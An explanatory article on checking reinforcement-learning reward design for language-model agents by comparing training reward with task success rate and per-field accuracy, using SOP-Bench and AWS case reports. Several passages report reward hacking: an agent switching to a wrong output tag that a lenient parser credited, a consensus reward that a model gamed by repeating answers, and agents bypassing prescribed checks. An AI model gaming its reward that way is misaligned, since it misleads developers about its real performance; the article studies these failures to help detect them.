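# Task success rate as a check on reward design for fine-tuned language-model agents

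## What the training reward and the external evaluation each measure

Task success rate is the share of tasks that an AI agent gets entirely right. Developers who train agents by reinforcement learning use it, often alongside per-field accuracy (the share of required fields that the agent fills in correctly), to check the training reward, the score that training is designed to increase. Code or a judging model chosen by the developers produces this reward, which may not measure the task well. If it doesn't, the reward can rise while the agent gets no better at the task, or gets worse. This is usually called reward hacking. An external evaluation scores the outcome that matters by rules independent of the reward, so developers can compare its results with the reward.

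### Agents, rollouts and the training loop

A language-model agent is a language model inside a program that lets it act. The model writes a request, such as to look up an account or run some code, the program carries it out and returns the result, and the model decides what to do next. Each exchange is a turn, and a rollout is one complete attempt at a task, including all its turns. The AWS documentation page *Multi-turn reinforcement learning* compares the agent to a customer-service representative who asks questions, looks up the account and tries a fix, and who learns only at the end whether the customer left satisfied.

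Reinforcement fine-tuning adjusts an existing model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, in a loop. The agent attempts a batch of tasks, and a reward function scores the record of each attempt, called a rollout. The training algorithm then changes the weights so that the choices made in higher-scoring rollouts become more likely and those in lower-scoring rollouts less likely, and the updated agent attempts the next batch. Unlike supervised fine-tuning, this process doesn't give the model correct rollouts to copy. It also needs many attempts. AWS's *Best practices for multi-turn reinforcement learning in Amazon SageMaker AI* gives the example of 128 tasks with eight rollouts each, or 1,024 rollouts per step. It recommends a simulated environment, since an agent learning by trial and error on live systems would issue real refunds and delete real records. AWS's *Amazon SageMaker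 AI launches multi-turn reinforcement learning for AI agent model customization* (2026) announced a service that runs the rollouts and the updates and charges by the token, but customers still have to write the reward function.

A common method for the update step is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which Shao, Wang and colleagues introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). The agent attempts the same task several times, and each attempt is called a rollout. The algorithm subtracts the group's mean reward from each rollout's reward, then divides by the group's standard deviation. The result, called the advantage, sets how strongly the update favours or disfavours that rollout. The advantages in a group always sum to zero, as *On the Policy Gradient Foundations of Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) shows, so a bonus that every rollout of a task earns equally has no effect on what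 the agent learns. If all the rewards in a group are equal, every advantage is zero and the agent learns nothing from that group, whether it failed every time or succeeded every time. In experiments on maths problems, He, Sun and colleagues report in *Advantage Collapse in Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) that this wasted 28–45% of training batches, though their formula for the measure counts groups within a batch.

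### Dense rewards and binary evaluations

One task in SOP-Bench, an Amazon benchmark of tasks that follow standard operating procedures in 12 business domains, is to carry out an aircraft inspection procedure and fill in a form with six fields. One field records whether the aircraft is ready, and the other five cover the mechanical and electrical inspections and various reports about components. Suppose a rollout gets five fields right. The benchmark uses exact match, which gives 1 if every field is correct and 0 otherwise, so the rollout scores 0. The sample reward function in AWS's *Best practices* scores each field separately and gives the same rollout 5/6, or about 0.83. A reward is binary if it gives credit only for complete success, and dense if it also gives credit for partial success.

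Exact match suits evaluation because whoever relies on the form needs every field to be correct. A single wrong field may be the one that records whether the aircraft is ready, but the per-field reward is 5/6 whichever field is wrong. The per-field reward suits training because the algorithm needs differences in reward between rollouts of the same task. Suppose four rollouts of the same inspection get five, four, four and three fields right. Under exact match, all four score 0, every advantage is 0, and the task contributes nothing to the update. Under the per-field reward, the advantages are about +1.41, 0, 0 and −1.41. The update moves the agent towards the rollout with five correct fields and away from the one with three, although no airline could use any of the four forms.

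How often this matters depends on how hard the tasks are for the model. In *Bench2Robust* (2026), which trains tool-using agents, a completed task earns up to 1 and a failed one earns up to 0.3, in proportion to how many of the required actions the agent got right. Without that partial credit, 38% of the training tasks had no variation in reward. The failed rollouts in such a group may differ a good deal along the way, as *TRCA* (2026) points out, but final outcomes alone cannot rank them. AWS gives speed as a second reason for a dense reward. Even when some rollouts succeed and others fail, a binary reward gives a failed form with five correct fields the same score as one with none.

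Training on a dense reward and evaluating with a binary measure is also established practice in research. *Reinforcement Learning for Long-Horizon Interactive LLM Agents* (2025) trained an agent on AppWorld, a benchmark of everyday errands across simulated apps. The reward was the fraction of a task's automatic checks that passed, over six rollouts per task, but the main result was the share of tasks on which every check passed.

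*MATCH* (2026) describes a flaw in partial-credit rewards for tool calls, where a model that picks the wrong tool still earns points for correct-looking arguments. Its fix is to give no credit for arguments unless the tool is right. Small format rewards can also cause problems. AWS's *Creating assets for multi-turn reinforcement learning* offers a sample reward in which a badly formatted answer loses 0.1 and a correct answer gains 1. The rationale is that 0.1 is too small for the model to profit from format alone. But GRPO's formula divides by the standard deviation, which removes the scale. If four answers are all wrong and only one has the right format, that one gets an advantage of about +1.73, the same as a single correct answer among three wrong ones when all four have the same format.

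Researchers disagree about which kind of reward trains better agents. In *Coverage, Not Targeting* (2026), a binary reward left a multi-turn agent worse than the untrained model, while *Nemotron-Research-Tool-N1* (2025) got better tool calls from a binary reward than from partial credit. *Explore More, Drift Less* (2026) later reached the top of the AppWorld leaderboard with a reward for outcomes only. AWS recommends using the same scoring rule for training and evaluation unless there is a concrete reason not to. When the rules differ, the training reward can rise without an increase in task success rate, even if there is no reward hacking. For example, an agent that goes from three correct fields to five on every form has improved, but its task success rate is still zero if no form is completely correct.

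### Three degrees of independence

An evaluation can stand closer to the reward or further from it, and the distance determines which errors it can expose.

The evaluation closest to the training reward applies the same scoring rule to new tasks. It measures held-out reward, so it is not an external evaluation in the sense used here. AWS's *Model evaluation* describes a job of this kind in Amazon's service, which runs the agent on prompts kept out of training and counts a rollout as a success when its reward reaches a threshold, 1 by default. The resulting success rate is a stricter measure based on the same reward.

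The held-out reward can expose learning that does not carry over. Laskar, Fu and TN (2026), in *SFT or RL for Tool-Calling Agents?*, trained six models on public collections of tool-calling examples and tested each one on unseen examples from every collection. Training and testing used the same code to read and compare the calls, but the reward gave partial credit, while the published results count only exact matches. After GRPO training on a collection called ToolACE, a model with 4 billion parameters fell from 76.6% to 41.4% exact match on the test examples in another collection, xLAM. It also fell on unseen ToolACE examples, from 28.1% to 25.5%. Part of the fall on xLAM may be because calling no tool is the right answer in more than half of ToolACE's training examples but never in xLAM. That cannot explain all of it, since supervised fine-tuning on ToolACE left the model at 75.5% on xLAM.

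Testing on new tasks cannot expose a mistake in the scoring code itself, because code that wrongly accepts an answer in training will also accept it in testing. To find such mistakes, developers need to keep the rollouts and mark them again with a strict scorer, the external evaluation's own code for reading and marking an answer. This catches a reward parser that is too forgiving about format, which happened in one of Amazon's own runs, and partial credit given to unusable answers. Both scores describe identical outputs, so a gap between them must come from the scoring rules rather than from harder tasks or luck in sampling. The second scoring will usually miss an error in the answer key, because the reward and the strict scorer tend to use the same key. If the key has the wrong inspection result for an aircraft, an agent that copies the error gets full marks from both.

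Exposing that requires a different source of truth, such as another benchmark, human judges, or results in use (for example, whether the customer had to call back). Some researchers simulate one. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a language model is trained against a reward model, which scores texts by predicted preference, and a separate "gold" model that was not used in the optimisation then grades the result. The separation is only partial, because the gold model also labelled the data used to train the reward model. The set-up can therefore reveal that the language model has exploited flaws in the reward model's approximation of the gold model, but it can't show whether the gold model matches what people want.

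The training reward and the external evaluation can diverge widely when a separate judge does the evaluation. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) reports one training run in which the rating from the run's own reward model rose from 1808 to 1972 between steps 320 and 460, while the rating from a gold evaluation fell from 803 to 502. The paper cautions that this divergence between ratings does not establish a decline in quality as people would judge it. The comparison also starts at step 320, where the gold rating peaked, so any later point would look like a fall. The gold rating dropped by about 75 points in the last ten steps alone, which suggests that the measure is noisy.

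Human judges can also audit an automatic evaluation before anyone relies on it. *Toward Scalable Verifiable Reward* (2026) describes an evaluation for agents in which language models simulate the tools, work out the final state of the task and judge it, and reports that people agreed with the verdicts more than 90% of the time. The measured success rate could still be wrong by up to ten percentage points, and a training run may improve it by no more than that. It therefore matters whether the errors are random or favour the kind of answer training encourages.

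Developers can combine these checks. For example, AWS recommends an external evaluation that measures exact match on a fixed test split. This evaluation uses different tasks and a different scoring rule than training does, but it keeps the benchmark's answer key.

### Reward validity

Reward validity is the degree to which raising the reward by training also raises success at the intended task. A set of existing outputs cannot establish it, because a reward may rank an untrained agent's answers sensibly but stop doing so once training moves the agent towards answers the reward's designers did not anticipate.

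*When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) tests several rewards, including one that needs no answer key. The model answers each question 16 times, and an answer earns the reward if it matches the most common one. If the model is usually right, the most common answer is a reasonable guess at the correct one. But a model can also earn more reward by giving the same answer more often, whether or not that answer is correct. When Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct was trained on maths problems this way, its reward increased but its performance got worse. Under the same reward, the performance of Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, a model specialised in maths, held steady. Whether a reward is valid therefore depends on the model, the tasks and the amount of training, so a developer who moves a reward that worked for one model to a new base model has to check it again.

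A high success rate doesn't show that the reward is valid. An agent that succeeds 80% of the time may have started at 85% and become worse because of a bad reward, while one that succeeds 15% of the time may have started at 5% and improved because of a good one. This is why AWS advises running the untrained model through the evaluation before training begins. A valid reward also neither requires nor guarantees a good benchmark. A benchmark measures the task the developers want done using its own answer key, and it leaves some things out. If a reward closely follows a flawed benchmark, the reward and the success rate will both rise and be misleading in the same way.

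When the reward rises and the external evaluation stays flat, developers know that something needs explaining. It is harder to tell what a rise in both scores shows about the reward. AWS reports that its agent's success rate and per-field accuracy both rose after training, and takes this as confirmation that the reward aligns with the evaluation. But the two scores shared an answer key and much of a scoring rule, and a quite different reward might also have raised both, for instance by teaching the agent the output format.

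## How task success rate and per-field accuracy are calculated and related

### SOP-Bench and its three measures

For each task in SOP-Bench, the benchmark with the six-field aircraft form, the agent gets a written procedure, the details of one case and a set of simulated tools, and must return a structured answer. Nandi, Datta and colleagues (2025) released the first version in June 2025 in *SOP-Bench*. The enlarged edition, published under the same title by Nandi, Datta and colleagues (2026), has 2,411 tasks in 12 business domains, from classifying dangerous goods to registering patients, but Schabert and Peters (2026), in *One Step at a Time*, count 2,163 tasks in 14 domains in the public download.

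Human experts wrote the procedures. Claude 3.5 Sonnet v2 then generated the cases, the correct answers and the code for the tools, and experts checked the results. The tools look up stored values instead of querying live systems, which keeps the evaluation reproducible. The benchmark includes two programs for running a model as an agent. The function-calling agent passes the model's tool requests to the tools and returns the results, for up to 10 rounds. The ReAct agent has the model write out its reasoning before each tool call, allows up to 15 rounds, and does not accept a final answer until the model has called at least one tool.

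Write n for the number of tasks, n_c for the number that the agent marks as complete, and n_a for the number it gets right. Nandi and colleagues define three measures:

- completion rate = n_c / n
- success among completed tasks = n_a / n_c
- task success rate (TSR) = n_a / n

The TSR equals the completion rate times the success rate among completed tasks, because n_c cancels. In the 2025 results for dangerous goods, the function-calling agent completed 68% of the tasks and got 87% of those right, which gives the TSR in the table, 0.68 × 0.87 = 0.59. Of every 100 shipments, the agent classified 59 correctly and 9 wrongly, and left 32 unfinished.

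This split matters for judging a reward because the TSR can rise without the agent getting any better at classifying. If training taught this agent only to finish every task, the TSR would rise from 59% to 87%, assuming the unfinished shipments were no harder than the others. They probably were harder, so the real gain would be smaller. An agent can also raise its success rate among completed tasks by giving up on difficult cases, without getting any more cases right. Giving up can't improve the TSR, because it counts an abandoned task as a failure.

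An agent can complete every task and still fail most of them. On the 150 aircraft inspection tasks in the 2025 results, the function-calling agent completed 100% and succeeded on 1%. The ReAct agent completed 97% and succeeded on 87%. Both ran on Claude 3.5 Sonnet v2, so the difference came from the program around the model.

In a February 2026 revision, Nandi and colleagues give different numbers for the same model and procedure, 51% with the function-calling agent and 13% with ReAct, which reverses the ranking. ReAct's fall of 74 points is too large for chance on a test of this size, so something in the tasks, the agent programs or the scoring must have changed. For Claude 4 Opus, a stronger model, they report completion rates of 99–100% on every procedure, so its TSR is almost the same as its success among completed tasks. It still scored 45% on aircraft inspection with function calling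 and 97% with ReAct.

The wording of the procedure can affect TSR as much as the program does. Schabert and Peters rewrote the procedures with explicit requirements, decision thresholds and the exact tool for each step, and the TSR of DeepSeek V3.2 rose from 61% to 83% across 12 domains with no change to the model's weights. To credit a rise in TSR to training, a developer therefore has to keep the program, the written procedure and the benchmark version the same before and after.

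The product rule holds for each procedure separately, but it generally fails for averages across procedures. Suppose an agent completes every task in one procedure and gets them all right, but in another it completes half the tasks and gets none right. Its average completion rate is 0.75 and its average success rate among completed tasks is 0.5. The product of these is 0.375, but the average TSR is 0.5.

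Developers can also pool all tasks, which gives more weight to procedures with more tasks, or average the procedures' scores, which gives each procedure equal weight. This choice can change whether a result is positive or negative. Schabert and Peters tested whether agents do better when they receive a procedure one step at a time. They counted a correct answer only if the agent had also called at least half of the expected tools. With the step-by-step format, GLM 5's success rate on this stricter measure fell by 2.9 percentage points when tasks were pooled but rose by 0.8 points when domain scores were averaged.

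Small changes are hard to interpret when the test set is small. With 150 tasks and a TSR of 45%, the standard error is about 4 points, so the 95% margin is roughly 8 points either way. The "±0.07" that Nandi and colleagues print under their average TSR reflects how much the 13 procedures differ from one another, not this sampling error.

### What per-field accuracy counts

Developers can compute per-field accuracy from the same outputs as SOP-Bench's three measures, although it is not one of them. For task i, let k_i be the number of required fields and c_i the number that the agent gets right. Per-field accuracy is the mean of c_i / k_i over all n tasks. It equals the TSR for a procedure with only one output field, such as SOP-Bench's customer service procedure, and can differ only when the answer has several fields, as in patient intake, which has six output fields and a final decision.

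Per-field accuracy can be averaged over tasks, which gives every task the same weight, or pooled by dividing all the correct fields by all the required fields, which gives every field the same weight. If an agent gets both fields right on a two-field form and four right on an eight-field form, the mean over tasks is 0.75 and the pooled share is 0.60. The two calculations agree when all forms have the same number of fields.

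Missing fields should count as wrong, and a task without a readable answer should score 0. If the developers drop unfinished tasks, an agent that returns half of its forms, with 90% of the fields right on each, gets a per-field accuracy of 0.90 instead of 0.45. Developers have more choice in how to score extra fields. Per-field accuracy as defined here ignores them. An exact-match rule may ignore them too, or it may fail any form that contains one, even if every required field is right.

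The scoring code also needs a rule for when two values match. An agent may write "class b" where the answer key has "B", and few people would count that as an error. Schabert and Peters ignore differences in case, strip prefixes, and accept some answers that contain the correct value or are contained in it. These rules prevent false failures but can also count wrong answers as correct. A containment check run before the prefix is stripped would accept "Class D" for a shipment whose correct class is A, because "class" contains an "a". The order of the steps therefore matters, and a developer comparing per-field accuracy with TSR should normalise values the same way for both.

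Fields that nearly always take the same value are a larger problem. Suppose that five of the six fields on a form read "no discrepancy" in 95% of cases, and the sixth is split evenly between two values. An agent that ignores the case and always writes the most common value in each field has a per-field accuracy of (5 × 0.95 + 0.50) / 6 = 0.875. Its TSR can't exceed 0.50, because it gets the sixth field wrong half the time. An agent with a per-field accuracy of 0.88 may have learned nothing about the cases. The accuracy of each field therefore needs to be compared with the score of the best constant answer.

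An agent that always gives the same answer can also score fairly well on TSR when there is only one field and it has few possible values. In SOP-Bench's "know your business" procedure, the agent has to approve a company or escalate the case to a person. The best combination of model and agent in the February 2026 results succeeded on 58% of the tasks, which would be poor if the cases were split evenly between the two answers and worse if they were not. On the easier of two procedures for detecting referral fraud, Llama 3.3 70B and DeepSeek-R1 both scored 52.5% with the ReAct agent and took under five seconds per task, while the best combination scored 98% and took 11 seconds. The matching scores could be a coincidence, but they would also occur if both models kept giving the same answer and it was right for 52.5% of the accounts.

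An agent can give varied and correct answers without following the procedure. When Schabert and Peters put the whole "know your business" procedure in the prompt, 31–49% of the correct answers, depending on the model, came from agents that had bypassed the prescribed checks. TSR and per-field accuracy score only the final answer, so neither shows whether an agent performed the checks.

### How far one measure limits the other

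Per-field accuracy sets limits on the TSR, and these follow from counting errors. Suppose every form has k required fields and the per-field accuracy is a. The average form then has k(1 − a) wrong fields. Each failed form contains at least one of them, so the share of failed forms is at most k(1 − a). A failed form also contains at most k of them, so the share of failed forms is at least 1 − a. Subtracting both from 1 gives

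max(0, 1 − k(1 − a)) ≤ TSR ≤ a.

Agents with the same per-field accuracy can have very different TSRs, depending on how their errors are spread across forms. If each form has six fields and per-field accuracy is 0.90, 100 forms contain 60 wrong fields. If each wrong field is on a different form, 60 forms fail and the TSR is 0.40. If all 60 are on the same ten forms, only those ten fail and the TSR is 0.90.

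If errors in different fields are independent, the TSR is the product of the field accuracies. With all six fields at 0.90, the TSR is 0.90⁶, or about 0.53. Unequal accuracies with the same mean give a lower product. For example, five fields at 1.00 and one at 0.40 also average 0.90, but their product is 0.40.

| Per-field accuracy, six fields | Lowest possible TSR | TSR if errors are independent and fields equally accurate | Highest possible TSR |
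|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0 | 0.26 | 0.80 |
| 0.90 | 0.40 | 0.53 | 0.90 |
| 0.95 | 0.70 | 0.74 | 0.95 |
| 0.99 | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.99 |

Assuming that errors in different fields are independent gives a convenient reference point, but I don't expect this to hold for real agents, because a hard case tends to cause errors in several fields at once.

Suppose half the cases are easy, with each field right 98% of the time, and half are hard, with each field right 82% of the time. The per-field accuracy is still 0.90, but the TSR is about 0.59, even if errors are independent within each case.

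Knowing the accuracy of each field narrows the range of possible TSRs further. A form is right only if every field is right, so the TSR can't exceed the lowest field accuracy. If the readiness field is right only 60% of the time, the TSR is at most 0.60, even if the other five fields are perfect and the average field accuracy is 0.93.

These limits assume that both measures cover the same tasks and fields and apply the same matching rules. If the success rule checks only the final decision, for instance, the TSR can exceed the per-field accuracy. If a pair of published numbers falls outside the limits, the two measures were probably calculated on different tasks or fields, or with different matching rules.

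The two measures can also move in opposite directions. Suppose an agent fills in half of its six-field forms perfectly and gets every field wrong on the other half, so its per-field accuracy and TSR are both 0.50. After training, it gets exactly five of six fields right on every form, which raises its per-field accuracy to 0.83 but lowers its TSR to 0. A per-field reward would increase substantially, even though the agent no longer produces any usable forms.

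### When the best answer depends on the measure

In that example, the agent could improve both measures by getting the last field right. But when it doesn't have enough information to determine the correct answer, it may have to choose which measure to do well on.

Take a form with two fields: whether a component has a fault (1 for yes, 0 for no) and whether the aircraft must stay on the ground. Given what the agent has found out, the correct form is (0, 0) with probability 0.4, (1, 1) with probability 0.3 and (1, 0) with probability 0.3. The first field is then 1 with probability 0.6, and the second is 0 with probability 0.7. The agent can give four answers:

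| Answer | Expected per-field accuracy | Probability that the whole form is right |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | (0.4 + 0.7) / 2 = 0.55 | 0.4 |
| (1, 0) | (0.6 + 0.7) / 2 = 0.65 | 0.3 |
| (1, 1) | (0.6 + 0.3) / 2 = 0.45 | 0.3 |
| (0, 1) | (0.4 + 0.3) / 2 = 0.35 | 0 |

The answer (1, 0) is best for per-field accuracy, because it has the more likely value in each field. The answer (0, 0) is best for the TSR, because it is the most likely complete form. If an agent starts by answering (0, 0) and training on a per-field reward moves it to (1, 0), its reward rises from 0.55 to 0.65 and its TSR falls from 0.4 to 0.3. This happens without a bug in the reward function or an exploit by the agent, because the agent has learned to maximize per-field accuracy, as the reward was designed to make it do.

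With three fields, the answer with the highest per-field accuracy can fail the task every time. If the correct form is equally likely to be (1, 1, 0), (1, 0, 1) or (0, 1, 1), each field has a two-thirds chance of being 1. The answer (1, 1, 1) then has the highest per-field accuracy, 0.67, but never matches the whole form. Answering with any one of the three possible forms would succeed a third of the time, with a per-field accuracy of 0.56.

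The same conflict occurs in multi-label classification, in which a program assigns several labels to one item, such as the topics of a news article. Hamming loss is the share of labels that are wrong, which corresponds to 1 minus per-field accuracy. Subset 0/1 loss is 1 if any label is wrong and 0 otherwise, so its average corresponds to 1 minus the TSR. *On Label Dependence and Loss Minimization in Multi-Label Classification* (Dembczyński, Waegeman and colleagues, 2012) showed that minimising the two losses can require different predictions. Predicting the most likely value of each label separately minimises Hamming loss, while predicting the most likely combination of labels minimises subset 0/1 loss.

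Dialogue research has a similar pair of measures. A restaurant-booking system records what the user wants in slots such as area, price and time. Slot accuracy is the share of slots with the right value, and joint goal accuracy is the share of turns at which every slot is right. If each of 30 slots is right 97% of the time and errors are independent, joint goal accuracy is only about 0.40. The constant-answer problem also arises here, because users mention only a few slots. If 25 of the 30 slots should be empty, a system that leaves every slot empty has a slot accuracy of 0.83 and a joint goal accuracy of 0.

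The two measures don't conflict when the agent can learn to give a perfect answer, since a form with every field right is best on both. They also agree when one complete form has a probability above one half of being right, because each of its values is then more likely to be right than any alternative. The two-field example didn't meet this condition, since its most likely form had a probability of only 0.4. The measures also favour the same answer if the fields are independent given what the agent knows, because the most likely combination then consists of the most likely value for each field.

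Most SOP-Bench tasks should meet the stronger condition because the procedure and the stored tool results are meant to determine the answer, though a faulty tool can prevent this, as Schabert and Peters found in one domain. But an agent may stop before calling a tool it needs, or the model may be unable to learn one of the rules. It then faces the same uncertainty as in the two-field example, and a per-field reward can push it towards a combination of values that is rarely right. If per-field accuracy rises while the TSR falls, a developer can check whether the agent had the information to fill in the whole form. If it did, more training on the same reward may still raise the TSR. Otherwise, more training may make the gap permanent, and improving the agent's access to the information is more promising than rewriting the reward.

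### Success over repeated attempts

A language model's answers vary between attempts, so an agent may succeed at a task once and fail at it later. The measure pass@k is the probability that at least one of k attempts at a task succeeds, averaged over tasks. The probability that all k attempts succeed is sometimes written pass^k. For a single task, if the attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability p, these probabilities are 1 − (1 − p)^k and p^k.

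Agents with the same TSR can differ widely on pass@k (at least one success in k attempts) and on success in all k attempts. Suppose one agent always succeeds on half of the tasks and always fails on the rest, while another has a 50% chance of success on each attempt at any task. Both have a TSR of 0.50. Over four attempts, the first agent scores 0.50 on both measures, while the second has a pass@4 of about 0.94 but succeeds on all four attempts only about 6% of the time. Pass@k suits work in which someone can check the attempts and pick a good one, such as code with reliable tests. Success on all k attempts matters more for work such as an aircraft inspection, where the result shouldn't depend on which attempt is used.

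GRPO needs differences in reward within a group, so an exact-match reward is useful only if at least one of the k rollouts succeeds and at least one fails. The probability of this is pass@k minus the probability that all k attempts succeed. For the consistent agent it is 0, so the agent would learn nothing from training on these tasks with an exact-match reward. For the inconsistent agent it is about 0.88. Developers therefore can't tell from a TSR of 0.50 before training whether a binary reward will work or whether they need a dense one.

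## Two case reports from Amazon

AWS bases its claim that a rise in both measures confirmed its reward on a single project, which it described in July 2026 in *Best practices for multi-turn reinforcement learning in Amazon SageMaker AI*. The account covers several failed runs and one successful run, and explains the failures in more detail.

### The aircraft inspection agent

In an early attempt, the AWS team trained an agent on all of SOP-Bench's procedures at once, and the reward went up and down without settling. AWS attributes this to competition between the tasks, which may be right, but the mix of tasks in each batch could also have contributed. Nandi and colleagues found average success rates ranging from 28% on video annotation to 94% on the easier referral fraud procedure, so a batch with more easy tasks would probably earn more reward even if the agent hadn't changed.

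The team then trained on aircraft inspection alone. The reward stalled at about 3.7 out of 5.0, the held-out reward fell, and the fine-tuned agent had a lower TSR on the benchmark than the untrained model. The team couldn't tell the cause from these results, so they read the rollouts and found it in the prompt. The written procedure contained an example of a completed form that left out a cross-check field the answer key required. The example also put the form inside the wrong tag, and the evaluation looks for the form only inside one particular tag (a label that marks where the answer begins and ends).

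An agent that copied this example exactly would fail every task, however well it carried out the inspection. The untrained model must sometimes have departed from the example, because its TSR was above zero before it fell. Training may have taught the agent to copy the example more closely, although AWS doesn't say so.

The team corrected the example and dropped the field the agent could not fill in. Both the training reward and the held-out reward then rose. On the benchmark, the TSR of a fine-tuned GPT-OSS 20B, a small open-weight model from OpenAI, increased by 13 percent and its per-field accuracy by about 16 percent. AWS takes these gains as confirmation of its reward.

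AWS also describes a run with a faulty reward function. The benchmark reads only forms inside a final_output tag, but the reward's parser also gave credit for forms inside a final_response tag. The agent learned to drop the final_output tag, so its reward rose while its score on the external evaluation fell. AWS doesn't name the procedure, but this was probably not the aircraft run, because the reward stalled in that one, although a wrong tag caused trouble in both.

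It isn't obvious why the agent switched tags. If the parser gave equal credit for either tag, the reward didn't directly favor the wrong one. Something else must have caused the switch, such as a prompt that showed the wrong tag, or a chance link early in training between that tag and correct answers. GRPO reinforces everything in a high-scoring rollout, including features that didn't affect the score. A reward that ignores something the evaluation requires can therefore let an agent drift away from it, even though the change earns the agent no extra reward.

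### The published reward function

AWS publishes the code for a per-field reward for the aircraft form. This can't be exactly the reward used in the stalled run, because its maximum is 1 and the maximum in that run was 5.0. AWS doesn't say which version trained the successful agent.

The function takes the agent's last message and passes it to a parser, which looks for a form inside the final_output tag. If the parser finds no readable form, the reward is −0.1. Otherwise the function goes through the fields in the answer key one at a time, converts both values to text, removes spaces at either end, ignores capital letters and counts the matches. The reward is the number of matches divided by the number of fields in the key. As a formula, where "readable" is 1 or 0:

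reward = share of fields correct − 0.1 × (1 − readable)

Averaged over tasks, this gives

mean reward = per-field accuracy − 0.1 × (1 − completion rate).

The mean reward and per-field accuracy therefore differ by at most 0.1, and they are equal when the agent always returns a readable form.

The table compares this reward with exact match for some possible answers to a six-field form.

| Agent's output | Per-field reward | Exact match |
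|---|---|---|
| All six fields right, correct tag | 1 | 1 |
| Five right and one wrong, correct tag | 0.83 | 0 |
| All six right, plus an invented seventh field | 1 | depends on the scorer |
| Readable but empty form | 0 | 0 |
| All six right, wrong tag | −0.1 | 0 |
| All six right, wrong tag, with a lenient parser | 1 | 0 |

The code checks only the fields in the answer key, so it doesn't penalize the invented field. AWS says that every field in the agent's output has to match the answer key, which suggests that the benchmark would count this form as a failure. But read literally, the same rule would pass a form that left out a required field. The wording doesn't make clear how the benchmark handles either case, so a developer would have to test the scorer.

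The code has another flaw, though the aircraft form probably doesn't trigger it. Python converts a missing field's value to the text "None", so if the correct value in the answer key is "none", the agent gets credit for leaving the field out. This wouldn't happen with the values in AWS's example, "true" and "success", but it could on a form that asks about allergies or previous violations.

AWS doesn't show the parser that caused the mismatch over tags, so a reader could not have found the fault by checking the published function.

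In a checklist in the same post, AWS says that no rollout from the untrained model should score higher on the training reward than on the evaluation, because a higher score would mean the reward gives credit for something the evaluation doesn't. But any per-field reward fails this check as soon as a rollout gets only some of a form's fields right. For a dense reward, it is more useful to check that every rollout with full reward also passes exact match. This would reveal the lenient parser if at least one sampled rollout used the wrong tag and had every field right.

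### What a gain of 13 percent could mean

AWS's results support its conclusion only if the agent really improved, the training caused the improvement, and a badly aligned reward would have been unlikely to produce the same result. AWS gives too little information to establish any of these.

The size of the gain is also unclear. A rise of 13 percent could mean 13 percentage points or 13% of the starting value, and AWS gives no starting value. The two can differ greatly. In *Improving Multi-Turn Tool Use with GRPO*, Dumitru, Rane and colleagues (2026) trained a 14-billion-parameter model to use many different software tools. Its pass rate at a threshold of 0.50 rose from 15.8% to 31.9%, a gain of 16 percentage points or 102%. Readers can calculate both figures because the paper gives the starting and final rates.

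Nandi and colleagues didn't test GPT-OSS 20B, so their results don't include the missing baseline. The models they did test had an average TSR of 33.4% on aircraft inspection. From that starting point, a relative gain of 13% would raise the TSR to 37.7%, or six or seven more correct forms in 150. A gain of 13 percentage points would raise it to 46.4%, or about 20 more correct forms in 150.

AWS also leaves out the number of test tasks, the number of training runs, the completion rates and the score of a stronger reference model. AWS itself advises running such a model through the evaluation before training, to learn what a good score looks like. Without that score, readers can't check whether the aircraft agent came close to a larger model's performance. The authors work for AWS, which sells the training service and promises in its launch notice that customers can train smaller models to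 match or exceed larger ones on their own tasks. The failures are the more credible part of the account because they don't help sell the service, though AWS's commercial interest doesn't make the 13 percent wrong.

Even if the improvement was real, the training may not have caused all of it, because the team had also changed the prompt and the form. AWS doesn't say whether it measured the untrained model again after these changes. Removing a field makes an exact match easier. If each field is right 90% of the time and errors are independent, the TSR is 53% with six fields and 59% with five, a gain of 6 points, or 11%, without any change to the model. The gain would be larger if the agent usually got the removed field wrong.

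Correcting the prompt can have a similar effect. In a pilot on customer service tasks, Schabert and Peters found that delivering the procedure one step at a time reduced accuracy by 14 points. The instructions led the agent to consider escalating a case before checking whether it had been resolved. Reversing that order shrank the loss to 4 points without changing the model's weights. AWS could separate the two effects by running the untrained model on the same test with the repaired prompt and the shorter form.

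The two gains are also not independent evidence. If the final reward resembled the published code, per-field accuracy was almost the same quantity as the reward, so its rise shows only that training raised the reward. TSR is more informative because it gives no partial credit, but it is scored against the same answer key as the reward.

### More readable forms could explain both gains

As with the dangerous goods agent, the TSR and per-field accuracy can both rise simply because the agent finishes more tasks. Let c be the completion rate, and let s and q be the success rate and per-field accuracy among readable forms. Then TSR = c × s, and per-field accuracy over all tasks = c × q. If training increases c without changing s or q, both measures grow by the same factor.

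For example, suppose the agent returns a readable form on 80% of tasks before training and 92% after. Both before and after, half of the readable forms are completely right, and 85% of the fields on readable forms are right. The TSR then rises from 40% to 46% and per-field accuracy from 68% to 78.2%, a relative increase of 15% in each. Rounding and chance results on a few forms could account for the difference between AWS's figures of 13% and 16%.

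The same explanation works if AWS meant percentage points. Suppose the completion rate rose by 20 points, with 65% of readable forms completely right and 80% of the fields in readable forms right. The TSR would then rise by 0.20 × 65 = 13 points and per-field accuracy by 0.20 × 80 = 16 points. These values are invented but ordinary for an agent that often gets the tag wrong, and AWS's team had struggled with tags before.

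The argument assumes that the newly readable forms are about as good as the others. If they come from harder cases, the TSR may grow by a smaller factor than per-field accuracy. In AWS's results, the TSR did grow by the smaller factor.

Better formatting alone is a much less likely explanation for the gains in Dumitru and colleagues' experiment. Coverage, their partial-credit measure, rose by 29%, while the pass rate rose by 102% at a threshold of 0.50 and by 125% at a threshold of 0.75. A change that only made more answers readable would have raised all three by roughly the same percentage, so the answers themselves must have changed. Because a language model judged the answers, this doesn't show that users would want the change.

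Returning more readable forms is a real improvement and should count toward the TSR, but it provides little evidence about the quality of the reward. A reward of 1 for any readable form, regardless of its contents, could have produced the same gain, and so could a per-field reward with mistakes in its answer key. Experiments with random or format-only rewards test this possibility directly. Publishing the completion rate before and after training would be simpler and would let anyone calculate s. The published reward function already records completion for every rollout.

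### How much of the gain could be chance

Suppose a developer tests two agents on separate samples of n tasks each, and both agents have a true success rate of about p. The standard error of the difference between their scores is √(2p(1 − p)/n). With p = 0.5 and 150 tasks per agent, this is 5.8 percentage points, so the 95% margin of error is about ±11 points. With 30 tasks per agent, the margin is about ±25 points.

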